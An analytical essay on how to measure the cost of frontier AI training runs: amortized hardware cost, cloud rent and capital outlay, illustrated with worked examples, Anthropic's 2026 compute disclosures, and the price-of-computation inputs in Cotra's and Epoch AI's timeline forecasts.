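Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, including servers and networking, and uses them for a 100-day training run as soon as they are ready. This round price is realistic. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on the cost of running AI models, assumes $285,000 for an eight-GPU server plus 18 percent for networking and storage, or about $42,000 per chip.

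The capital outlay is $4 billion. The cluster's value falls by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so by the linear formula it loses 8.8 percent, or $353 million, in 100 days. (The exact formula gives $338 million.) If the chips are H100s, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $20 million, so the amortized cost is $373 million. Renting the run's 240 million chip-hours at $2.50 an hour would cost $600 million.

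The outlay is therefore about eleven times the amortized cost and nearly seven times the rent. The rent is 1.6 times the amortized cost.

### Rebuilding the rent

The formula should account for the gap between $373 million and $600 million. Interest on $4 billion at 10 percent a year comes to $110 million over 100 days. If customers use the cluster only 80 percent of the time, dividing the sum of value loss and interest by 0.8 gives $579 million, and adding electricity brings the total to $599 million.

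The result almost exactly matches the market rent, but this is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the building and the provider's profit. The cluster's servers can draw about 127 megawatts, so at Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt the site would cost $1.5 billion. Repaying that with interest comes to about $54 million over the 100 days. The five-year contract in *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* allows the provider a profit margin of about 20 percent on cost.

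The table adds both items. It also shows the result if chips lose 18 percent of their value a year, the rate at which A100 rents have fallen since 2020, instead of the 28 percent that the price-performance trend implies.

| Part of the rent for 100 days | Chips lose 28% a year | Chips lose 18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value loss | $353 million | $217 million |
| Interest at 10% | $110 million | $110 million |
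| Building and power supply | $54 million | $54 million |
| Idle time, with chips in use 80% of the time | $129 million | $95 million |
| Electricity | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total cost | $666 million | $496 million |
| Total with 20% profit | $799 million | $595 million |

A provider charging $600 million in rent could therefore be making a 20 percent profit or failing to recover its costs, depending on whether its chips hold their value well or lose value in line with the trend.

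Published calculations have the same ambiguity. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) calculates the hourly cost of an H100 from a price of $50,000 per chip, of which it writes off 90 percent, plus electricity. It arrives at $1.89 an hour, 1 percent above the market rent it uses, even though it counts no interest and no building. Writing off the chip over three years would account for $1.71 of that. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a vendor's blog post, itemizes the hourly cost of a server with eight H100s:

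| Item | Cost per server-hour |
|---|---|
| Depreciation | $5.48 |
| Cost of capital | $3.16 |
| Space in a data center | $2.58 |
| Electricity | $1.78 |
| Network, insurance and other fixed costs | $1.16 |
| Spare parts | $1.10 |
| Total | $15.26 |

CloudRift's total is $1.91 per chip, of which only $0.69 is depreciation. The first calculation comes within two cents of this because its faster depreciation makes up for the costs it omits. Depreciation and electricity, the items that the amortized measure counts, make up 48 percent of CloudRift's total. This is consistent with Cottier and colleagues' finding that rental prices average about twice the amortized cost.

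Idle time is one of the largest uncertainties. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) divides the hourly cost of a chip by the share of time it is in use, so a chip that costs $0.78 an hour when always busy costs $1.11 per useful hour at 70 percent use. *Who Pays for Thinking?* does the same for its $285,000 server and gets $1.90 per busy hour at 90 percent use, $2.40 at 70 percent and $3.40 at 50 percent, all excluding energy.

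Financing affects the cost less than idle time does. Borrowing at 13 percent instead of 10 percent would add $33 million to the cost of the illustrative cluster, before accounting for idle time. SemiAnalysis calculates that even a relatively poor operator borrowing at 13 percent can run an H100 for $1.525 an hour, all costs included. That is well below the $2.78 an hour in the table's first column, so SemiAnalysis must assume a cheaper server, slower depreciation or less idle time.

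Actual rents vary more than the calculated ones. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that in September 2026 specialist cloud companies listed H100s at about $2 to $3.50 an hour. Microsoft charged $6.98, and Amazon's eight-chip servers worked out at $6.88 per chip. At Microsoft's list price the illustrative run would cost $1.7 billion, more than twice the rebuilt rent even when that rent includes profit. A customer renting 100,000 chips would negotiate, so the list price is a poor basis for conversion.

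Chip shortages can also push rent above the level the formula gives, because the formula assumes that anyone who finds the rent too high can buy a chip instead. When renters cannot buy, owners can charge more than their costs. At the one-year H100 contract prices tracked by SemiAnalysis, the rent for the illustrative run would have risen from $408 million in October 2025 to $564 million in March 2026, while the cost to a developer that already owned the chips would not have changed.

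The formula can also reveal inconsistent inputs. An H100 at its 2022 price of $34,000 comes to about $68,600 with the server and network factors that Cottier and colleagues use. At that price, the value loss alone would be $606 million over the 100 days, so an owner charging $2.50 an hour would lose money even before any other expenses. The price made sense in the summer of 2023, when the H100 rented for more than $8 an hour. Converting one measure into another requires a price and a rent from the same period.

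### The ratio of outlay to amortized cost

Buying the hardware for a frontier run costs one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times) more than the run's amortized cost, according to Cottier and colleagues. They note that the ratio depends on when the developer trains the model and for how long. The amortization formula shows how. Electricity aside, a run's cost is proportional to the price of the cluster, so dividing the outlay by it cancels the price and leaves only the hardware's age and the length of the run:

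> Outlay ÷ amortized hardware cost ≈ 1,130 ÷ days × 10^(0.14 × age in years)

The 1,130 is the number of days in a year divided by the yearly loss of 0.322. The ratio is lower for longer runs, which use up more of the hardware's value, and higher for older hardware, which has less value left to lose. GPT-4's run lasted about 95 days and began when the A100 had been available for 1.75 years, so the ratio is 1,130 ÷ 95 × 1.76, or about 21. Including electricity lowers this to about 20, which matches the ratio between the published figures of $800 million and $40 million.

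| Length of run | New hardware | 1 year old | 2 years old | 3 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 days | 34 | 47 | 65 | 90 |
| 100 days | 11 | 16 | 22 | 30 |
| 200 days | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 |

The 33-day run in the table has the median training time in the data Cottier and colleagues use. Most of the ratios fall between 10 and 100, which explains the gap Cottier and colleagues report. The ratio drops below 10 only when a developer trains for more than about 113 days on new hardware, or for even longer on older hardware.

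The ratio of capital outlay to amortized hardware cost depends only on the dates and the depreciation rate. The number of chips and the price of each one cancel out, so the ratio is more certain than either cost. Changing the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.10 raises GPT-4's ratio to about 25, and a rate of 0.18 lowers it to 19.

No single ratio of capital outlay to amortized cost works for every model. Applying GPT-4's ratio of 20 to the illustrative cluster would give an amortized cost of $200 million, a little over half of the correct $373 million. Training times have also grown by a factor of 1.2 a year. If that growth continues and developers keep training on hardware of the same age, the ratio will shrink by about a sixth every year.

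The ratio of outlay to rent is simpler, because it needs no depreciation rate. At $2.50 an hour, the rent on a $40,000 chip equals its purchase price after 16,000 hours, or 667 days, so the ratio for a run is 667 divided by its length in days. GPT-4's A100s cost about $32,000 each installed and rented for roughly $1.37 an hour under a long contract, which raises the figure to about 970 days. The 95-day run therefore has a ratio of about 10, which matches the ratio of the $800 million outlay to the $78 million rental estimate.

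The ratio of rent to amortized cost changes little with the age of the chips. On new chips at the trend rate, the rebuilt rent before profit is 1.8 times the amortized cost. If the chips were two years old, their value loss and interest would be about half as large, but the building and electricity would cost the same. The rent would fall to about $390 million and the amortized cost to $205 million, a ratio of 1.9. Doubling the amortized cost therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the rent for chips of either age, provided the developer pays market prices for them. This method does not work for Google, whose own chips cost it far less than their rent suggests.

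### Two runs with reported costs

The table sets the two estimates by Cottier and colleagues beside the reported costs of BLOOM and OPT:

| | BLOOM-176B | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized estimate | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Reported cost | $1.2 million | $1.98 million |
| Rental estimate | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |

BLOOM's reported cost is closer to the amortized estimate than to the rental estimate, and closer still if the amortized estimate is $900,000, a figure that also appears in the paper. OPT's reported cost is higher than both estimates and closer to the rental one.

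Both reported costs are less certain than they look. BLOOM's assumes that the whole project cost €3 million, but the model's web page gives a range equivalent to $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing. The final run's 37 percent share of that range is $0.7 million to $1.9 million, which includes the amortized estimate and almost reaches the rental one. Because the range is stated in terms of cloud computing, it may itself be a rental price.

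The comparison for OPT has the same problem, because Meta's figure of $2,500 an hour may also be a rental price. The amortized estimate is about $880 an hour and the rental estimate is $1,890. If Meta's figure is a rental price, the comparison shows only that the rental estimate used too low a rate.

Adding the costs of interest, the building and idle time would bring both amortized estimates a little closer to the reported costs. At 1.8 to 1.9 times the amortized estimates, BLOOM would come to about $1.5 million, 25 percent above its reported cost, and OPT to about $1.3 million, 34 percent below.

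Two runs are enough to rule out a tenfold error in either method, but not to show which is better, because the methods' estimates differ by only about a factor of two and the reported costs are uncertain by nearly as much. Both models trained on A100s, and BLOOM used about a fiftieth of GPT-4's chip-hours, so the runs don't test the TPU prices that make Google's costs so uncertain or the discounts that large buyers negotiate.

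## From a company's compute bill to one training run

BLOOM and OPT are unusual because their developers published something close to the cost of a run. The companies that train the largest models publish, at most, their total spending on computing. That total includes serving customers, experiments and failed attempts as well as final runs. It can also mix cost measures, because a company records rented chips differently from chips it leases or owns.

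### What the companies report

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its public offering, and its amendments of 2 and 10 November. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that $5.6 billion of the 2026 spending came in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first.

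The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter at $9.9 billion, nearly three times the first quarter's. Sacra, an investment research site, gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months. That is more than half of Anthropic's operating expenses for the period, which CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports as $34.5 billion.

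The bill probably grew faster than the computing it paid for. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about half of the third-quarter bill was for capacity Anthropic took under short-term commitments. Anthropic expects to use more of this capacity in the near term and says it costs significantly more than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. The same training run would therefore have cost more on the short-term chips than on those under multi-year contracts.

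OpenAI has no public prospectus because it filed for a share sale confidentially. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that the sale will not happen this year, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic will spend about $29 billion on compute that year if its fourth quarter matches its third. The two totals may not cover the same costs, since Anthropic's comes from financial statements and OpenAI's is a single figure from testimony.

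### Money spent and money promised

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. By 10 November it had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About 8 percent of this, $70.7 billion, falls due in the year to 30 September 2027, which is nearly twice what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

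The payments run until 2045, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Subtracting the first year leaves $381 billion over the next thirteen quarters, or about $117 billion a year. From 2031 the average drops to $30 billion a year. Most of the cloud contracts and chip leases end by the mid-2030s, but some of the power and data center agreements last 20 years, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

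Anthropic can leave some of these contracts more easily than others. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses their chips. Its deals with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. The first deal, from May 2026, cost $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic has since agreed to a full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, at which the notice period would cost about $9 billion.

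Reuters estimated from an earlier confidential draft of the prospectus that about 80 percent of a planned $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). That draft predates many of the contracts in the November total.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $518 billion to $895 billion between late September and early November, as Anthropic signed new contracts and reporters added up different sets of deals. Some totals included agreements with no fixed price, which Anthropic leaves out of its own total. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts those agreements at a further $150 billion to $175 billion.

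The compute bill for a past period is the better starting point for estimating what an existing model cost. Commitments are of little help because most of the chips they cover have yet to arrive, and Anthropic will use them to serve customers as well as to train models.

### One run in three sets of books

A developer can rent chips by the hour, lease them for years or buy them, and the same run looks different in its accounts in each case. The earlier example of a 100-day run on 100,000 chips at $40,000 each shows how large the difference can be.

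A renter pays the cloud company $600 million, at $2.50 per chip-hour, and records the fee as an operating expense. The renter has no capital spending.

A lessee takes control of particular chips for several years and pays their owner a fixed rent, as Anthropic does for some of its TPUs. At Epoch AI's factor of $0.24 a year per dollar of hardware, leasing the $4 billion cluster for five years would cost $960 million a year, or $263 million for the 100 days.

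American accounting rules divide leases into two kinds. With an operating lease, the lessee records the even rent, $263 million for the 100 days, as an operating expense. With a finance lease, which is closer to buying on credit, the lessee writes off the chips over the five years, or $219 million for the 100 days, and records the interest separately. The interest would be about $70 million for the first 100 days and would shrink as the lessee repaid the debt.

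An owner records $4 billion of capital spending when it buys the cluster, then depreciates it. On a six-year schedule, depreciation for the 100 days would be $183 million.

| Developer | Paid up front | Operating expense for the 100 days | Interest, recorded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renter | nothing | $600 million | none |
| Lessee with an operating lease | nothing | $263 million | none |
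| Lessee with a finance lease | nothing | $219 million | about $70 million |
| Owner, six-year schedule | $4 billion | $183 million | depends on borrowing |

The lessee and the owner would also pay about $74 million for the building and electricity, which the renter's fee already includes. Even with that added, the renter's operating expense is roughly twice theirs. Part of the gap is the provider's profit and its allowance for idle chips. The rest comes from accounting, because the lessee and the owner would both record less expense for the chips than the $353 million in value the cluster would lose based on the price-performance trend.

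A company's operating expenses can change even when its computing does not. If a developer moved all its work from rented chips to its own, its operating bill could fall by half without any change in the models it trained. Its capital spending would jump at the same time, so an outsider looking at only one of the two figures would misjudge the change.

### How Anthropic records its computing

Anthropic rents most of its chips for now, and leases or owns the rest. It has agreed to pay Google about $121 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for cloud capacity over seven to ten years. It records the expense "as compute becomes available to us", according to Tom's Hardware. The bill therefore includes reserved chips that sit idle.

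Anthropic records training as a research and development expense in the period when it has the computing capacity. It does not spread the cost over the months or years in which the finished model earns money, whereas a manufacturer would spread the cost of a new factory over the years it is in use. A quarter with a large training run can therefore show a loss even if the model later earns back its cost many times over.

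Leases are still a small part of what Anthropic owes on contracts already running. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), purchase commitments, which include the cloud contracts, make up $313.8 billion of the $320.0 billion in the company's table of obligations. Operating and finance leases make up the remaining $6 billion or so.

The table cannot include the leases that Anthropic has signed but not yet begun, which totaled $321.4 billion at the end of June and start between 2026 and 2028. The largest are five-year leases of TPU equipment from Broadcom, with rent of about $161 billion excluding interest. If that sum is the principal, interest at the rate implied by Epoch AI's factor would bring the payments to about $193 billion. If these are finance leases, the $32 billion of interest would never appear in Anthropic's operating expenses.

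Anthropic also leases buildings. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, disclosed in July by the data center company TeraWulf. Anthropic says its strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to chips later, so the lease on a building may begin well before the lease on the machines inside it. Part of the rent for a new site could then cover time before any model trained there.

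Anthropic owns relatively little computing hardware. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its compute bill for the same period. A supply agreement for AMD hardware, which Anthropic expects to exceed $20 billion, could change that from 2027. Anthropic expects capital spending and leases to make up a growing share of its investment in computing. As that share grows, its operating bill per chip-hour should fall, so comparing yearly bills would understate the growth in its computing.

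Cloud fees make up most of the current bill, so of the three cost measures it is closest to the cloud rental price. Halving the bill therefore gives a rough estimate of the amortized cost, although this estimate is probably too high for the third quarter of 2026 because of the premium on short-term capacity.

### Serving customers

The largest known item to remove is the cost of running finished models for customers. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on this in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost up to $640 million more. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

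That last use may no longer be small. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Mint, and each one used computing capacity. Anthropic does not disclose the split, so an outsider cannot subtract the internal use separately.

Epoch AI has made the same division for three companies. It used press reports for Anthropic's 2025 spending, before the prospectus came out, and prospectuses for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The table adds the Tom's Hardware estimate for 2026, with free access counted as serving.

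| Company and period | Research and training compute | Serving compute | Research and training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $3.02 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

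Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, but they are fairly consistent with the prospectus. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost 160 percent of its revenue in 2025. Using Epoch AI's revenue figure of $4.5 billion, that comes to $7.2 billion, compared with $6.8 billion for the sum of Epoch AI's two compute figures.

The shares differ mainly because the companies have different numbers of customers. Z.ai's revenue for the half-year was $27 million, so it had little customer usage to serve. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Its spending on research and training grew about fivefold over that period, but its spending on serving grew only 2.3-fold. Tom's Hardware suggests that a shortage of chips held serving costs down, since Anthropic says its customers want more computing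 than it has. In a year with plentiful chips, training's share could be lower.

### Experiments and failed attempts

Besides doing final runs, developers use research computing to test designs on small models before committing to a large one, restart runs that go wrong and train models they later abandon. To estimate the full cost of developing a model, Cottier and colleagues multiply the computing used in its final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4. These factors imply that the final run took between 25 and 83 percent of the development computing.

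One direct measurement comes from BLOOM, whose final training run used 37 percent of the project's energy, so the whole project used about 2.7 times as much energy as the run. The estimates for GPT-4 imply a similar factor, but they are not independent evidence because they assume such a factor. BLOOM was a small research project, and a company with tens of thousands of chips may well run more experiments for each model it releases.

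Epoch AI later found that final training runs took a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which implies that the total was more than twice what those runs used. If the range from 1.2 to 4 applied to whole companies, this finding would exclude the part below 2.

Cottier and colleagues' factor covers the work that led to one model, so it does not quite apply to a company's whole compute bill. A company's research budget also pays for methods it never uses, models it never releases and early work on models that come out a year later. A developer could spend 1.5 times the cost of the final run on developing one model and still devote most of its research budget to other things. The company-wide share is the right one for narrowing down a company's bill, and the single-model factor is better for estimating development cost from the known cost of a run.

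An outsider can estimate the computing used in a final run from the size of the model and its training data, but has no comparable way to estimate the computing used in experiments. To work out how a company divided its research computing between the two, one must know the research budget and every final run in it. An error in either one changes the estimate for experiments. For example, a large final run that the developer never announced would be counted as an experiment.

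### Staff

The compute bill excludes salaries, so staff costs must be added to get the cost of developing a model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of that cost for four older models, which works out to between 41 and 96 cents for every dollar spent on hardware and energy.

For GPT-4, the $90 million of hardware cost over the whole development and about $6 million of electricity would then become a total of roughly $135 million to $190 million. Treating the cost of the final run, $41 million with electricity, as the cost of the model would understate it by a factor of three to five.

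More recent figures suggest that staff now cost somewhat less relative to computing. MiniMax spent $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, or 34 cents for every dollar of research computing. Z.ai spent 39 cents. Both figures cover all staff, including those who did not work on models, so researchers alone cost less.

Two Chinese companies are weak evidence of a trend, and their pay may be lower than at American laboratories. Anthropic's figures give only an upper limit on staff costs. In 2025 it spent $2.9 billion on everything except compute, including marketing and offices, or 71 cents for every dollar of research computing. The ratio for staff alone was therefore lower, but it could still be within the range for the four older models.

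### What Anthropic's bill can bound

For the first half of 2026, the steps from Anthropic's bill toward its final runs look like this:

| What remains | Amount |
|---|---|
| The whole compute bill | $8.95 billion |
| Without paying customers | about $6.6 billion |
| Without free access | about $5.9 billion |
| Final runs, if they took less than half, as at OpenAI in 2024 | less than about $3 billion |

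Only the first three rows come from Anthropic's accounts or from estimates close to them. The last row assumes that Anthropic divides its research computing as OpenAI did two years earlier, which nobody outside the company can check. With the factor of 1.2 to 4 instead, final runs would have cost between $1.5 billion and $4.9 billion. If Anthropic spent heavily on its own use of Claude, all these figures are too high.

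The $3 billion is a rental figure, so the amortized cost would be nearer $1.5 billion. The $3 billion also covers every final run in the half-year. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and it may have trained parts of these models before July. Some releases may also share a run, since Observer reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are variants of one underlying model. Because the number of runs is unknown, the $3 billion is an upper limit for one run and can't be used to calculate an average.

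The accounts give no useful lower limit on the cost of one training run. Anthropic could have used nearly all of its research computing for experiments in those six months and trained its next large model in the summer. A 100-day run can also span two reporting periods, so neither period's bill includes its full cost.

The upper bound for OpenAI is even looser. If two-thirds of its $50 billion went to research and training, as at Anthropic, and final runs took less than half of that, all of its final runs in 2026 would together cost less than about $17 billion at rental prices. That total could cover one run costing several billion dollars or a dozen costing a few hundred million each.

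## The cost measure inside compute-anchored timeline models

Dividing up a company's compute bill gives, at best, an upper limit on what its largest run has cost so far. Compute-anchored timeline models need the cost of runs that nobody will attempt for years. They work out how much computation a developer could pay for in each future year from one identity:

> Affordable computation = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

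Both terms on the right contain dollars, and they cancel only if they are the same kind of dollars.

### Matching and mixing the measures

Take the earlier example of a 100-day run on 100,000 chips at $40,000 each. If the chips are H100s working at 40 percent of their peak speed, the run performs 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing that by each of the run's three costs gives three different prices of computation:

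| Cost measure | Spending on the run | FLOP per dollar | Spending × FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | $373 million | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Cloud rental price | $600 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Capital outlay | $4 billion | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |

The last column must be the same in every row, because each price is the run's computation divided by the cost beside it. A forecaster gets the right answer by taking both numbers from any one row.

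The compute estimate is wrong when the spending figure and the FLOP per dollar come from different rows. Multiplying the $600 million rent by the FLOP per dollar of outlay gives 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 6.7, the ratio of the outlay to the rent. Multiplying the $4 billion outlay by the FLOP per dollar of amortized cost gives 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 10.7. Confusing rent with amortized cost causes a much smaller error, a factor of 1.6.

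A mixed cost measure shifts the forecast date more when affordable computation grows slowly. If affordable computation grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold error moves the date by a little over a year. If spending doubles every two years and FLOP per dollar every two and a half, affordable computation grows only 1.9-fold a year, and the same error moves the date by three years.

The outlay row also depends on the length of the run, which hardly affects the other two rows. A 200-day run on the same cluster would do twice as much computation for the same $4 billion, so FLOP per dollar of outlay would double. Anyone who forecasts with purchase budgets has to assume a run length as well as a chip price.

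Spreading the purchase price over a chip's whole working life does not avoid this problem. An H100 that works for four years performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of its $40,000 price. This is a kind of amortized price, so it should be multiplied by amortized spending. Multiplying it by the $4 billion outlay instead gives all the computation the cluster will do in four years, nearly fifteen times what the run uses.

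### Cotra's price of computation

The best-known model of this type comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. Cotra, of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. She estimated the computation required mainly by comparison with the human brain. She then forecast the price of computation, how much a developer would spend on the final training run, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed.

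Cotra based her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar on the cost of renting a chip. In a comment that Hadshar quotes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, she later explained, "I was using the rental price of a V100 (~$1/hour)". She assumed that the chip would reach about a third of its peak speed. Nvidia rates the V100 at about 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a third of that for one hour comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, close to her figure. Her starting price needed no assumption about how long a chip lasts, because the cloud provider had already allowed for that in the rent.

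*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts that examines Cotra's model, recommends rental prices as a convenient proxy for the price of computation. However, public rental prices overstate the cost of computation for a company that owns its hardware.

Cotra corrected for this in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), where she concluded that her 2020 starting price had been too pessimistic by a factor of nearly ten. She multiplied three corrections:

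- 2.5, because Nvidia's A100, released in late 2020, did two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100
- 2.5, because large companies pay two to three times less than the rent she had used
- 1.5, because developers had learned to run chips at about half of peak speed instead of a third

Only the second correction changes the cost measure. It replaces a public rental price with what a large company actually pays, so spending in Cotra's model must then be measured the same way. The correction is close to the factor of two that Cottier and colleagues found between rental prices and amortized costs. The revised price is therefore nearer to an amortized cost than to a cloud provider's list price, although Cotra described it as a better deal rather than as depreciation.

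GPT-4 offers a rough check on Cotra's prices. She expected FLOP per dollar to double every 2.5 years, so her original price implies 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar by mid-2022, and her revised price implies 1.6 × 10¹⁸. GPT-4's training run used about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and got 2.8 × 10¹⁷ per dollar of rent and 5.4 × 10¹⁷ per dollar of amortized cost. The original price was therefore too pessimistic on both measures, while the revised price was too optimistic by a factor of six for rent and three for amortized cost. Part of that second gap arises because GPT-4's chips ran at about 32 percent of peak speed rather than 50 percent. Even at 50 percent, the revised price would imply about twice as many FLOP per dollar as the amortized cost does. One run with leaked specifications can't settle the matter, but it suggests that the true figure in 2022 was between Cotra's two estimates.

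Depreciation enters Cotra's forecast of later prices. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she explained how FLOP per dollar could rise about 144-fold in twenty years as the product of several improvements. Better transistors give a factor of three, and chips specialized for deep learning give six. Chip companies spreading their research costs over more sales, buyers spreading a chip's price over a longer life once progress slows, and economies of scale each give a factor of two.

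The factor for longer chip lives depends on the cost measure. If chips lose value half as fast, the amortized cost of a run on new hardware falls by about half. The rent falls by less, because interest stays the same. At 10 percent interest, cutting the yearly loss of value from 28 to 14 percent lowers the sum of that loss and interest from 38 to 24 percent of the chip's price, a factor of 1.6. The capital outlay does not fall, since the buyer still pays for the whole chip. Someone who ran Cotra's model on purchase budgets would have to remove the factor of 2 for longer chip lives and use 72 instead of 144.

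### Cotra's spending on the largest run

Cotra's spending forecast starts with the training run for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. It was the most expensive run in a published paper at the time, at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and roughly $1 million. At her 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that much computation would cost $1.3 million, so the spending forecast also starts from a rental price. She guessed that unpublished runs had already cost $2 million to $8 million.

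From there she projected $1 billion for the largest run in 2025, which requires spending to double about every six months, since ten doublings in five years turn $1 million into $1 billion. After 2025 she slowed the growth to a doubling about every two years, reasoning that a company would be willing to spend about $100 billion on a run by 2040. (Reaching $100 billion implies a doubling time of 2.3 years, since doubling every two years would give $181 billion.) She capped long-run spending at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, which she assumed would grow by 3 percent a year.

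The numbers in Cotra's model are consistent because both terms were originally based on rental prices. Her argument for $100 billion is harder to classify. It cites the cash that large technology companies held, more than $100 billion each at Microsoft and Alphabet, and what such a company might borrow, perhaps another $100 billion to $500 billion. Companies buy clusters with cash and loans, so these funds limit their capital outlay.

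At $2.50 an hour for a $40,000 chip, a 100-day run with a rental price of $100 billion needs a cluster worth $667 billion. That exceeds one company's $100 billion in cash plus the top of Cotra's range for borrowing. If $100 billion were instead the most a company could spend on the cluster, a 100-day run on it would have a rental price of $15 billion, and the developer could afford only 15% of the computation the model implies.

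Two things weaken this objection. A developer can rent hardware that someone else has financed, as Anthropic does. Cotra also expected the whole project, including experiments, data and staff, to cost two to ten times as much as the final run. A $100 billion run would then belong to a project costing $200 billion to $1 trillion, and a budget in the upper part of that range would cover a $667 billion cluster, which could also run the experiments. Even if the objection is right, the correction is small compared with the forecast's uncertainty. With algorithms halving the required computation every 2.5 years, a factor of 6.7 delays the date by about two years, while Cotra considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

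### Epoch's two-year replacement time

Epoch AI's 2023 study of training costs uses the same identity backwards. It starts with the computation that past runs used and divides by FLOP per dollar to find what they cost:

> FLOP per dollar = peak speed per dollar × 35% utilization × two years

The two years are the replacement time from the earlier GPT-4 comparison, so this is an amortized cost, and it covers only the GPUs.

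Under this method, a $10,000 V100 spread over two years of continuous use costs $0.57 an hour, compared with Cotra's $1. The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of measure. Epoch AI calculated costs once from the general trend in GPU prices and once from the prices of the chips developers actually used, and the second estimates were about twice as high.

Most of these problems don't affect growth rates. A different replacement time would shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Epoch AI was therefore more confident in its growth rates than in its dollar figures.

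The dollar figures matter once a forecaster compares them with a fixed limit. Epoch AI adopted Cotra's limit of 1 percent of GDP, which was $233 billion for the United States in 2021, and asked when the cost of the most expensive run would pass it. Extending the trend for all systems gave 2032. Epoch's best guess assumed that growth would slow, with the cost rising 1.6-fold a year from $380 million in 2025. On that assumption the cost would reach the limit in 2040, with a 90 percent interval from 2033 to 2062.

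Cotra's limit applies to rent, but the rising cost compared with it is amortized. At $1 an hour instead of $0.57, the best guess would reach the limit about a year earlier. Treating the limit as a purchase budget moves the date more. Buying the GPUs for a 100-day run costs 7.3 times the amount given by Epoch AI's method, and servers and networking double that. The cluster's purchase price would then pass the $233 billion limit around 2034, six years before the run's amortized cost does. Both corrected dates fall within Epoch AI's interval, although 2034 is close to its early end.

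### Later models with the same structure

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* builds on the biological anchors report. It starts with the same three factors and uses them to simulate how quickly AI would go on to automate cognitive work, including the work of improving AI. Users can change each parameter in an online version.

A three-factor structure does not determine the cost measure, so an extension of Cotra's model keeps her measure only if it keeps her inputs. If a user leaves a rental price as the starting price but replaces the spending input with a company's announced capital budget, the simulation will still run, but its estimate of affordable computation will be several times too high. In a takeoff model the error could spread further, because the size of the largest run affects how much research AI can automate, which affects how fast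 later runs improve.

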